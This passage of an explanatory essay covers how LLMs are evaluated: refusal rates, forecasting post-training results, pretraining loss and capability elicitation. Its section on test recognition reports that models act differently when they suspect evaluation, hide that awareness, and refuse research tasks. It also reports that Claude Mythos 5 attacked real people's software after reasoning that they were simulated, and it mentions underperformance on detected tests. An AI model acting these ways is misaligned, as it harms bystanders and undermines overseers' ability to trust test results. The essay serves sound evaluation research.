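| Qwen 7B | 13.7 | 89.5 | 75.8 |
| Llama, one run | 29.5 | 94.9 | 65.4 |
| Llama, another run | 74.8 | 89.3 | 14.5 |

Qwen 7B and the model from the second Llama run would score the same on a test with only harmful prompts, although that Llama model also refuses three quarters of harmless requests.

Base models, which have had no post-training, also refuse some harmful requests. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models 100 harmful instructions in a chat layout. The base models refused 48% on average and their chat versions 90%, while both refused 3% of harmless requests. This fits the idea that a base model predicts text, since a refusal is a likely reply to a harmful request in a transcript of a user and an assistant.

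The exact rates are uncertain, partly because a program counted a response as a refusal if it began with a common phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry". This method misses refusals worded differently, and it would count a response that apologises and then complies. Kissane and colleagues also warn that small changes to the prompt can greatly alter what a base model writes. According to a follow-up comment on their post, another base model, Pythia 12B, refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain chat layout and all of them after an introduction that described a helpful and polite assistant. Many of those refusals, however, were claims that it didn't understand or couldn't do the task.

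Two of the three original base models also came out after ChatGPT, so their pretraining text may contain refusals by chatbots. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on older text and still refused about half of the harmful requests. So post-training makes refusals much more common, but a refusal in a chat layout doesn't prove that a model has been post-trained.

### When the model recognises the test

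A benchmark result predicts how a model behaves in ordinary use only if the model behaves similarly on the benchmark. Suppose a model acts badly in 1% of the scenarios it classifies as likely tests and in 10% of the others. If it classifies 80% of the benchmark's scenarios as likely tests, the measured rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. If it never classifies ordinary use as a likely test, the rate there is 10%.

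The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tried to measure such suspicion. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated work at an AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. Another model played the users and made up the tools' results.

To measure how often models brought up being tested without being asked, Souly and colleagues had a language model search the transcripts for mentions of it, and people reviewed transcripts that it flagged. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned first, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. The rate for GPT-5 was zero, but its reasoning wasn't available to search. A model that mentions being tested doesn't necessarily believe it, since models often raised the possibility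 and then carried on as if the situation were real.

The measured rate also depends on the counting rule. The model running the test could go back and try a different approach, so one scenario could have several branches. If a model mentions a test in the first of three branches but not in the others, the rate is 100% if a mention in any branch counts, 33% if the branches are averaged, and 0% if only the last branch counts. Souly and colleagues measured the rate in all three ways.

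They also tested whether models could recognise a test when asked. In one version, a model picked which of two transcripts was more likely to come from an evaluation. In the other, it classified the conversation it had apparently just had. The real transcripts came from AISI's use of Claude Code, a coding assistant.

A model can recognise a test from an unrealistic environment, such as a tool that returns implausible results, or from the task itself. To separate these two cues, Souly and colleagues summarised the tasks in real transcripts and ran them again in the simulation. When the tasks matched, the best model picked out the simulated transcript only 62% of the time, and most models did worse than chance. They did much better on the sabotage scenarios, often citing the high stakes. More realistic tools won't stop a model from recognising a test by its task. This matters less if real users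 bring the same tasks, because the model would then be just as likely to mistake ordinary use for a test.

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage, but Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused the research tasks, and a refusal gives little evidence of how the model would have carried out the task.

Counting how often a model mentions being evaluated can also give a false impression of progress, because a model can get better at recognizing evaluations while mentioning them less. *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from the policy institute IAPS, reports that AISI found Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

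AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This figure isn't comparable with the 17.1% for Opus 4.5, which came from a different test, and it doesn't mean that the model changed its behaviour that often.

For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used readings of the model's internal activity to judge whether awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. It found this in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or in which direction. An experiment can estimate this by changing the model's awareness while keeping the task the same. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a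 Problem*, describes one in which covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it.

If awareness generally works in that direction, good behaviour in a suspected test is weak evidence about ordinary use, but bad behaviour still counts. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend weighing the evidence this way in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They studied an AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people unconnected to the task. In simulated replays, the model often reasoned, without valid justification, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

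## How can evaluators estimate what a model could do under a better setting?

A score can understate a model's ability if the model holds back on what looks like a test, but also for simpler reasons, such as an unsuitable prompt or missing post-training. Developers have to choose a base model before they pay for its post-training, when it may still be unable to answer a plain question, so they mainly need to rank the candidates correctly. Safety evaluators need to know how high a score could go, because if they mistake a poor prompt for a missing ability, they might clear a model that a more persistent user could get to do something dangerous.

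### Tuning checkpoints lightly

*No Second Run* (2026), a report by the groups SII and Xinxu AI, describes the pretraining of 801-30B, a base model with 30 billion parameters. A full run takes months and the developers could afford only one, so they had to judge from saved checkpoints whether more training was still helping. They tested checkpoints as they were, then tuned a copy of each on 6.3 billion tokens of mathematics, science, code and instruction-following examples and tested the copies. These are the average scores for one stretch of the run, from 4.1 to 7 trillion tokens:

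| Training step | Base score | Score after light tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 123,000 | 60.96 | 65.34 |
| 138,000 | 60.94 | 65.98 |
| 159,000 | 61.41 | 66.22 |
| 180,000 | 61.31 | 65.98 |
| 195,000 | 60.92 | 66.61 |
| 210,000 | 60.76 | 66.83 |

Base scores did not improve over almost 3 trillion tokens of training, while the tuned copies gained about 1.5 points. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens, base scores again stayed nearly flat, at around 65, while tuned scores rose from 70.54 to 72.93.

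The developers also compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.796 for 13 checkpoints from the first stage of training and 0.438 for 10 later ones. The higher figure mostly reflects the difference between early and late checkpoints within the first stage. Among the six checkpoints in the table, the correlation is about −0.55, but their base scores differ by at most 0.65 points, so their order may be mostly noise.

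The developers tuned each checkpoint only once, with a single random seed, so a small difference between neighbouring checkpoints means little. The overall rise is more convincing, because the tuned score rose from one checkpoint to the next in 10 of 12 cases across the two flat stretches, which noise alone would rarely produce.

A bigger problem is that the base scores average 22 benchmarks, while the tuned scores average 13 others meant for post-trained models. Those 13 may have left more room for improvement. Running the base checkpoints on them too, with solved examples in the prompt, would show how much of the hidden progress depends on tuning.

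The developers checked their recipe on Qwen3-30B, where a lightly tuned copy of the base model beat the official post-trained version on 10 of the 13 benchmarks. This shows that the recipe is strong, but not that light tuning ranks base models in the same order as full post-training would, which is necessary for a forecast.

More pretraining doesn't always make a model a better starting point for post-training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), a checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens scored 36.3% on GPQA after post-training on mathematics, higher than both a checkpoint from 4.9 trillion tokens and the final one. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), on post-training DeepSeek-V4 models, chooses between checkpoints with extra pretraining by tuning the original model and the further-trained one in the same way. It then compares the results, so the gain from tuning itself cancels out.

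### Learning curves

A single light tuning run gives one point on a curve. *No Second Run* also compares how quickly different base models improve as they see more tuning data, and fits each model's scores with

```
s(N) = b + k · log10(N / N0)
```

Here N is the amount of tuning data, N0 is the amount at the first tuned checkpoint, b is the score at that checkpoint, and k is the gain from each tenfold increase in data.

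In an invented example, model A has b = 50 and k = 5, and model B has b = 44 and k = 10. A leads by 6 points at N0 and by 55 to 54 with ten times as much data, but B leads by 64 to 60 with a hundred times as much. To reach 60, A needs 100 times N0 and B needs only about 40 times. A developer should choose A unless they have plenty of tuning data.

The formula eventually predicts scores above 100, so it is safest within the range of data that the developer has tried. Both b and k also depend on what the tuning data contains, just as scores depended on the choice of practice data in Wang and Heckel's experiments.

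### The best of several settings

Evaluators can also look for hidden ability by trying several settings and keeping the highest score. OLMES does this with two answer formats. For each benchmark, *No Second Run* takes the best result among scoring by probability, prompting with examples and prompting without examples. The best setting can change during training, so a fixed choice could make a checkpoint look worse than it is. This change occurred on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions.

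Taking the highest score across several settings tends to overestimate a model's accuracy, because the highest score is partly due to luck. If a model's true accuracy on a 200-question test is 60% under every setting, each measured score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. With independent errors, the best of three scores would average 63% and the best of ten would average 65%. The inflation is usually smaller because the settings share the same questions, which makes their errors partly correlated. An evaluator can remove most of it by using half of the questions to choose the setting and reporting the score on the other half.

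Unequal effort is harder to correct. A developer that tries 30 prompts on its own model and one on a competitor's will find more hidden ability in its own, even if neither score is inflated by luck. Comparing models by their best scores is therefore fair only if each model gets the same list of settings, and even then the list may suit one of them better. When *No Second Run* compares 801-30B with other companies' models, it fixes the settings in advance instead of taking each model's best score.

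The report describes the best score as a more complete estimate of a model's "capability ceiling". I would be more cautious with the word "ceiling", since an untried setting could always produce a higher score.

### Tuned prompts

An evaluator can also use training to find a prompt. Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026) do this in *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, which Erkan explains in a post for the AI company Aleph Alpha. A model turns each token of its prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. The method puts 10 extra vectors in front of the question and adjusts only those, not the model's weights. This takes 80 steps on the benchmark's training questions, or about a minute and a half for a model with 7 billion parameters.

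In one example, a base model correctly calculates that a girl in a GSM8K problem found 16 seashells. It then keeps writing, repeating the question and answering it wrongly, so the grading program never finds the 16. With the tuned vectors in front of the question, the model writes its calculation, gives 16 in the required format and stops.

Erkan and colleagues measured separately whether answers were correct, regardless of format, and whether they were in the right format. During tuning, correctness stayed flat while correct formatting rose to between 90% and 100%, which suggests that the vectors teach the format and not the subject. However, the correctness measure is lenient on open questions, because a judge model accepts any response that contains the right answer. This helps a base model that keeps writing and gives several answers.

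With tuned prompts, the ranking of base models also came close to the ranking of their post-trained versions. Ordinary prompts with three examples or none gave exact-match scores near zero. Many models therefore tied, and the program sorted them alphabetically. These prompts are a weak baseline because simpler fixes exist for a model that doesn't stop generating text. *BOSE* (Luan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) ends the response as soon as a base model writes "Problem:", the word that introduces each question in its prompt. It also uses solved examples, a very short instruction and cloze scoring for multiple choice. With this setup, scores rose more steadily during the training of the paper's small models on most benchmarks, but became less steady on Minerva.

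Training ten vectors gives the model less capacity to learn the subject than the same amount of fine-tuning on the whole model. But both methods need training questions, and both teach the model a benchmark's conventions.

### Measuring probability before a model can succeed

Base models can't do some tasks, whatever the prompt. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix real problems in software projects by issuing commands over many steps. Base models can't reliably write the commands, so they score near zero, and their scores can't be used to rank them.

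Evaluators can instead measure how much probability a base model gives to a solution that works, usually in bits per byte (BPB):

```
BPB = −Σ log2 P(token | earlier tokens) / number of bytes in the solution
```

A lower bits per byte (BPB) means the model assigns the solution a higher probability. A byte holds one character of ordinary English text or code, and dividing by bytes makes models with different tokenizers comparable. Suppose one model splits a 40-byte solution into 10 tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5, while another splits it into 5 tokens and gives each 0.25. Both give the whole solution the same probability, which takes 10 bits, so both have a BPB of 0.25. Averaging per token would make the first model look twice as good, with 1 bit per token against 2 for the second.

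Probability gives an early signal because it improves while whole answers are still almost always wrong, as with the ten-token answers discussed under emergent abilities. Suppose a fix is 50 tokens long, and one model gives each token a probability of 0.7 while another gives each token 0.8. Both models are unlikely to produce the fix in a hundred tries, but the first has a loss of 0.51 bits per token and the second only 0.32.

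The measure has two weaknesses. A fix with one wrong character can have almost the same BPB as a fix that works, and a model gets no credit for preferring a different fix that also works.

### Forecasting which base models will make good coding agents

Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, used BPB to predict how ten base models would perform as coding agents after post-training. They recorded successful attempts by strong models, then replayed them and reran each task's tests after every code change to find the first change that made the tests pass, which they call the decisive step. They then gave each base model the record up to that point and measured the BPB of the action that followed.

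Averaging BPB over all the steps gave a ranking of base models that correlated at 0.915 with the SWE-bench Verified ranking of their post-trained versions. Scoring only the decisive step raised the correlation to 0.964. This is a small change with only ten models, because the sum of the squared differences in rank fell from 14 to 6, and swapping two models that are two places apart can change that sum by 8. The results are good evidence that BPB ranks these models well, but much weaker evidence that the decisive step is the best place to measure it.

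HumanEval and MBPP, two ordinary tests of writing short programs, did far worse, with correlations of −0.394 and 0.091. With only ten models, the negative correlation is compatible with no relationship. RepoBench, which tests code completion using other files in the same project, had a much higher correlation of 0.830.

Yu and colleagues also tried two methods that address BPB's weaknesses. In the first, the base model had to choose the working action from a list that included three failed ones, which gave a correlation of 0.867. In the second, the model wrote 32 continuations from the decisive step and the task's tests checked them, so any working fix counted. The correlation was 0.951.

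The ten post-trained models came from different companies with different training methods, so Yu and colleagues also tuned three of the base models identically:

| Base model | BPB | SWE-bench Verified, identical tuning | SWE-bench Verified, public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.149 | 28.5% | 38.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.100 | 53.1% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B | 0.092 | 61.2% | 69.2% |

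The order is the same in every column, but three models would match a given order by luck one time in six.

Training on the type of task tested could also affect the forecast. The pretraining data for 801-30B included more than 100 billion tokens of recorded agent work. A base model trained on such records may predict an agent's next action well partly because it has learned their style. It may still be the best choice, since the same familiarity could help it in post-training, but its BPB would be a weaker indicator of how well it can program.

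### Telling good answers from flawed ones

Open-ended advice and creative writing can't be checked with tests the way a program can. For these tasks, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, tested whether base models could distinguish good answers from flawed ones. One language model wrote both answers, a good one that met every criterion on a list and a flawed one of similar length that broke some of them. A second language model then checked both. On 100 sampled items, people agreed with the resulting labels 92% of the time.

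Across 16 base models, accuracy at picking the good answer had a correlation above 0.9 with the tuned versions' scores on the matching open-ended benchmarks. Accuracy on knowledge tests such as MMLU correlated only weakly with scores on HealthBench, a test of medical advice. The models ranged from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters, so size probably explains some of the strong correlation. A small reinforcement learning experiment is more informative because the smaller model did better, as forecast. Qwen3-4B was forecast to do better than the larger Qwen2.5-7B, and it scored higher on HealthBench after the same training.

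Some of the scores are oddly low. Qwen2.5-7B picked the good answer only 40% to 43% of the time on a test with two options, where guessing would give 50%. Li and colleagues define their measure as a comparison of log-probabilities, but their set-up has examples answered "A" and "B" and a limit on output length, which suggests that the models generated their choices as text. If so, unreadable answers could explain the low scores, and the forecast would partly measure how well a base model follows a format.

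Forecasts are much less accurate for individual problems. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) tries to predict which problems a new post-training run will help with. For two base models, the best signal from the base model correlated with the gains at 0.36 and 0.17. The gains of one existing post-trained version from another family were a better predictor, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.34. An existing post-trained version is therefore a better guide to what the next run will fix than tests of the base model.

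Developers can also forecast a score before they train the model. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fit a simple curve that relates benchmark accuracy directly to training compute, at a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws*, predict a large model's pass@k from models trained with less compute, using those models' training compute, their parameter and token counts, or the probability they assign to reference solutions. These forecasts assume that the larger model continues the trend of the smaller ones, so a change in training data or method can make them inaccurate.

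### What pretraining loss says about ability

In November 2026, OpenAI published a long record of how well its base models predict text, measured by log-perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes log-perplexity as a common measure for AI developers. It is the average negative log-probability of the tokens that actually came next, which is also what pretraining minimises (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). On code that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct next token. GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91 (40%), and a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics had one of about 0.76 (47%).

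METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed the data for 13 of the models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

OpenAI's recent base models have become much better at predicting OpenAI's code. That measure, log-perplexity, leaves out post-training, so it doesn't show how well a finished model solves problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. According to Pachocki, writing out reasoning also helps a model solve problems without lowering log-perplexity. Anthropic's chief science officer,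 Kaplan (2026), similarly writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, raises the concern that perplexity comparisons between models may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A per-byte measure would avoid that problem. The set of held-out code is also small.

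Even if the acceleration is real, it may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research all at once. If so, a fast fall in 2026 would be a delayed catch-up, and extending the trend line would overestimate future progress.

### Strong elicitation in safety tests

A dangerous-capability test is meant to find out what a model could do for a determined person who keeps trying after a prompt fails. Safety evaluators therefore use strong elicitation, which can include better prompts, tools, repeated tries and fine-tuning. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that default settings can miss capabilities.

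Strong elicitation doesn't show how a model tends to behave. METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026) describes work on the separate question of whether AI systems may take catastrophic actions in practice, as opposed to whether they could. If an evaluator pushes a model hard to attack a computer network and it succeeds, that is little evidence of how often it would attack one unprompted.

Keeping the best of many settings does less harm in a capability test than in a comparison of models. A lucky success can lead the evaluator to overestimate what the model can do, but that is the more cautious mistake. The evaluator can also check for luck by rerunning the best setting on new tasks.

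Failures are harder to interpret. Suppose a model fails a task in all 30 independent tries. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true success rate could still be as high as 9.5%, and at that rate, 50 tries would almost certainly include at least one success. The 9.5% limit applies only to the prompt and tools the evaluator used.

Testing a model with increasing amounts of effort helps evaluators estimate how it would score with even more. For example, a model might complete 5% of dangerous tasks with basic prompting, 12% with ten times the effort and 19% with a hundred times. If the evaluator's threshold for concern is 25%, all three scores are below it, but another tenfold increase would take the model to 26% if the trend continued. Scores of 5%, 7% and 7% would be much more reassuring. The evaluator can also try the same prompts and tools on harmless tasks that need similar skills and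 that the model is known to manage. If the model fails those too, the setup is probably at fault.

If scores have levelled off and the set-up works on harmless tasks, a negative result is evidence that people with similar tools and no larger budget are unlikely to get the model to do the dangerous task. The evidence is weaker if the model may have underperformed because it detected the test. The result also applies only to the version tested. Post-training can greatly raise capability with almost no change in pretraining loss, as GPT-4o and o3 illustrate, so a developer who trains the model further has to repeat the test.
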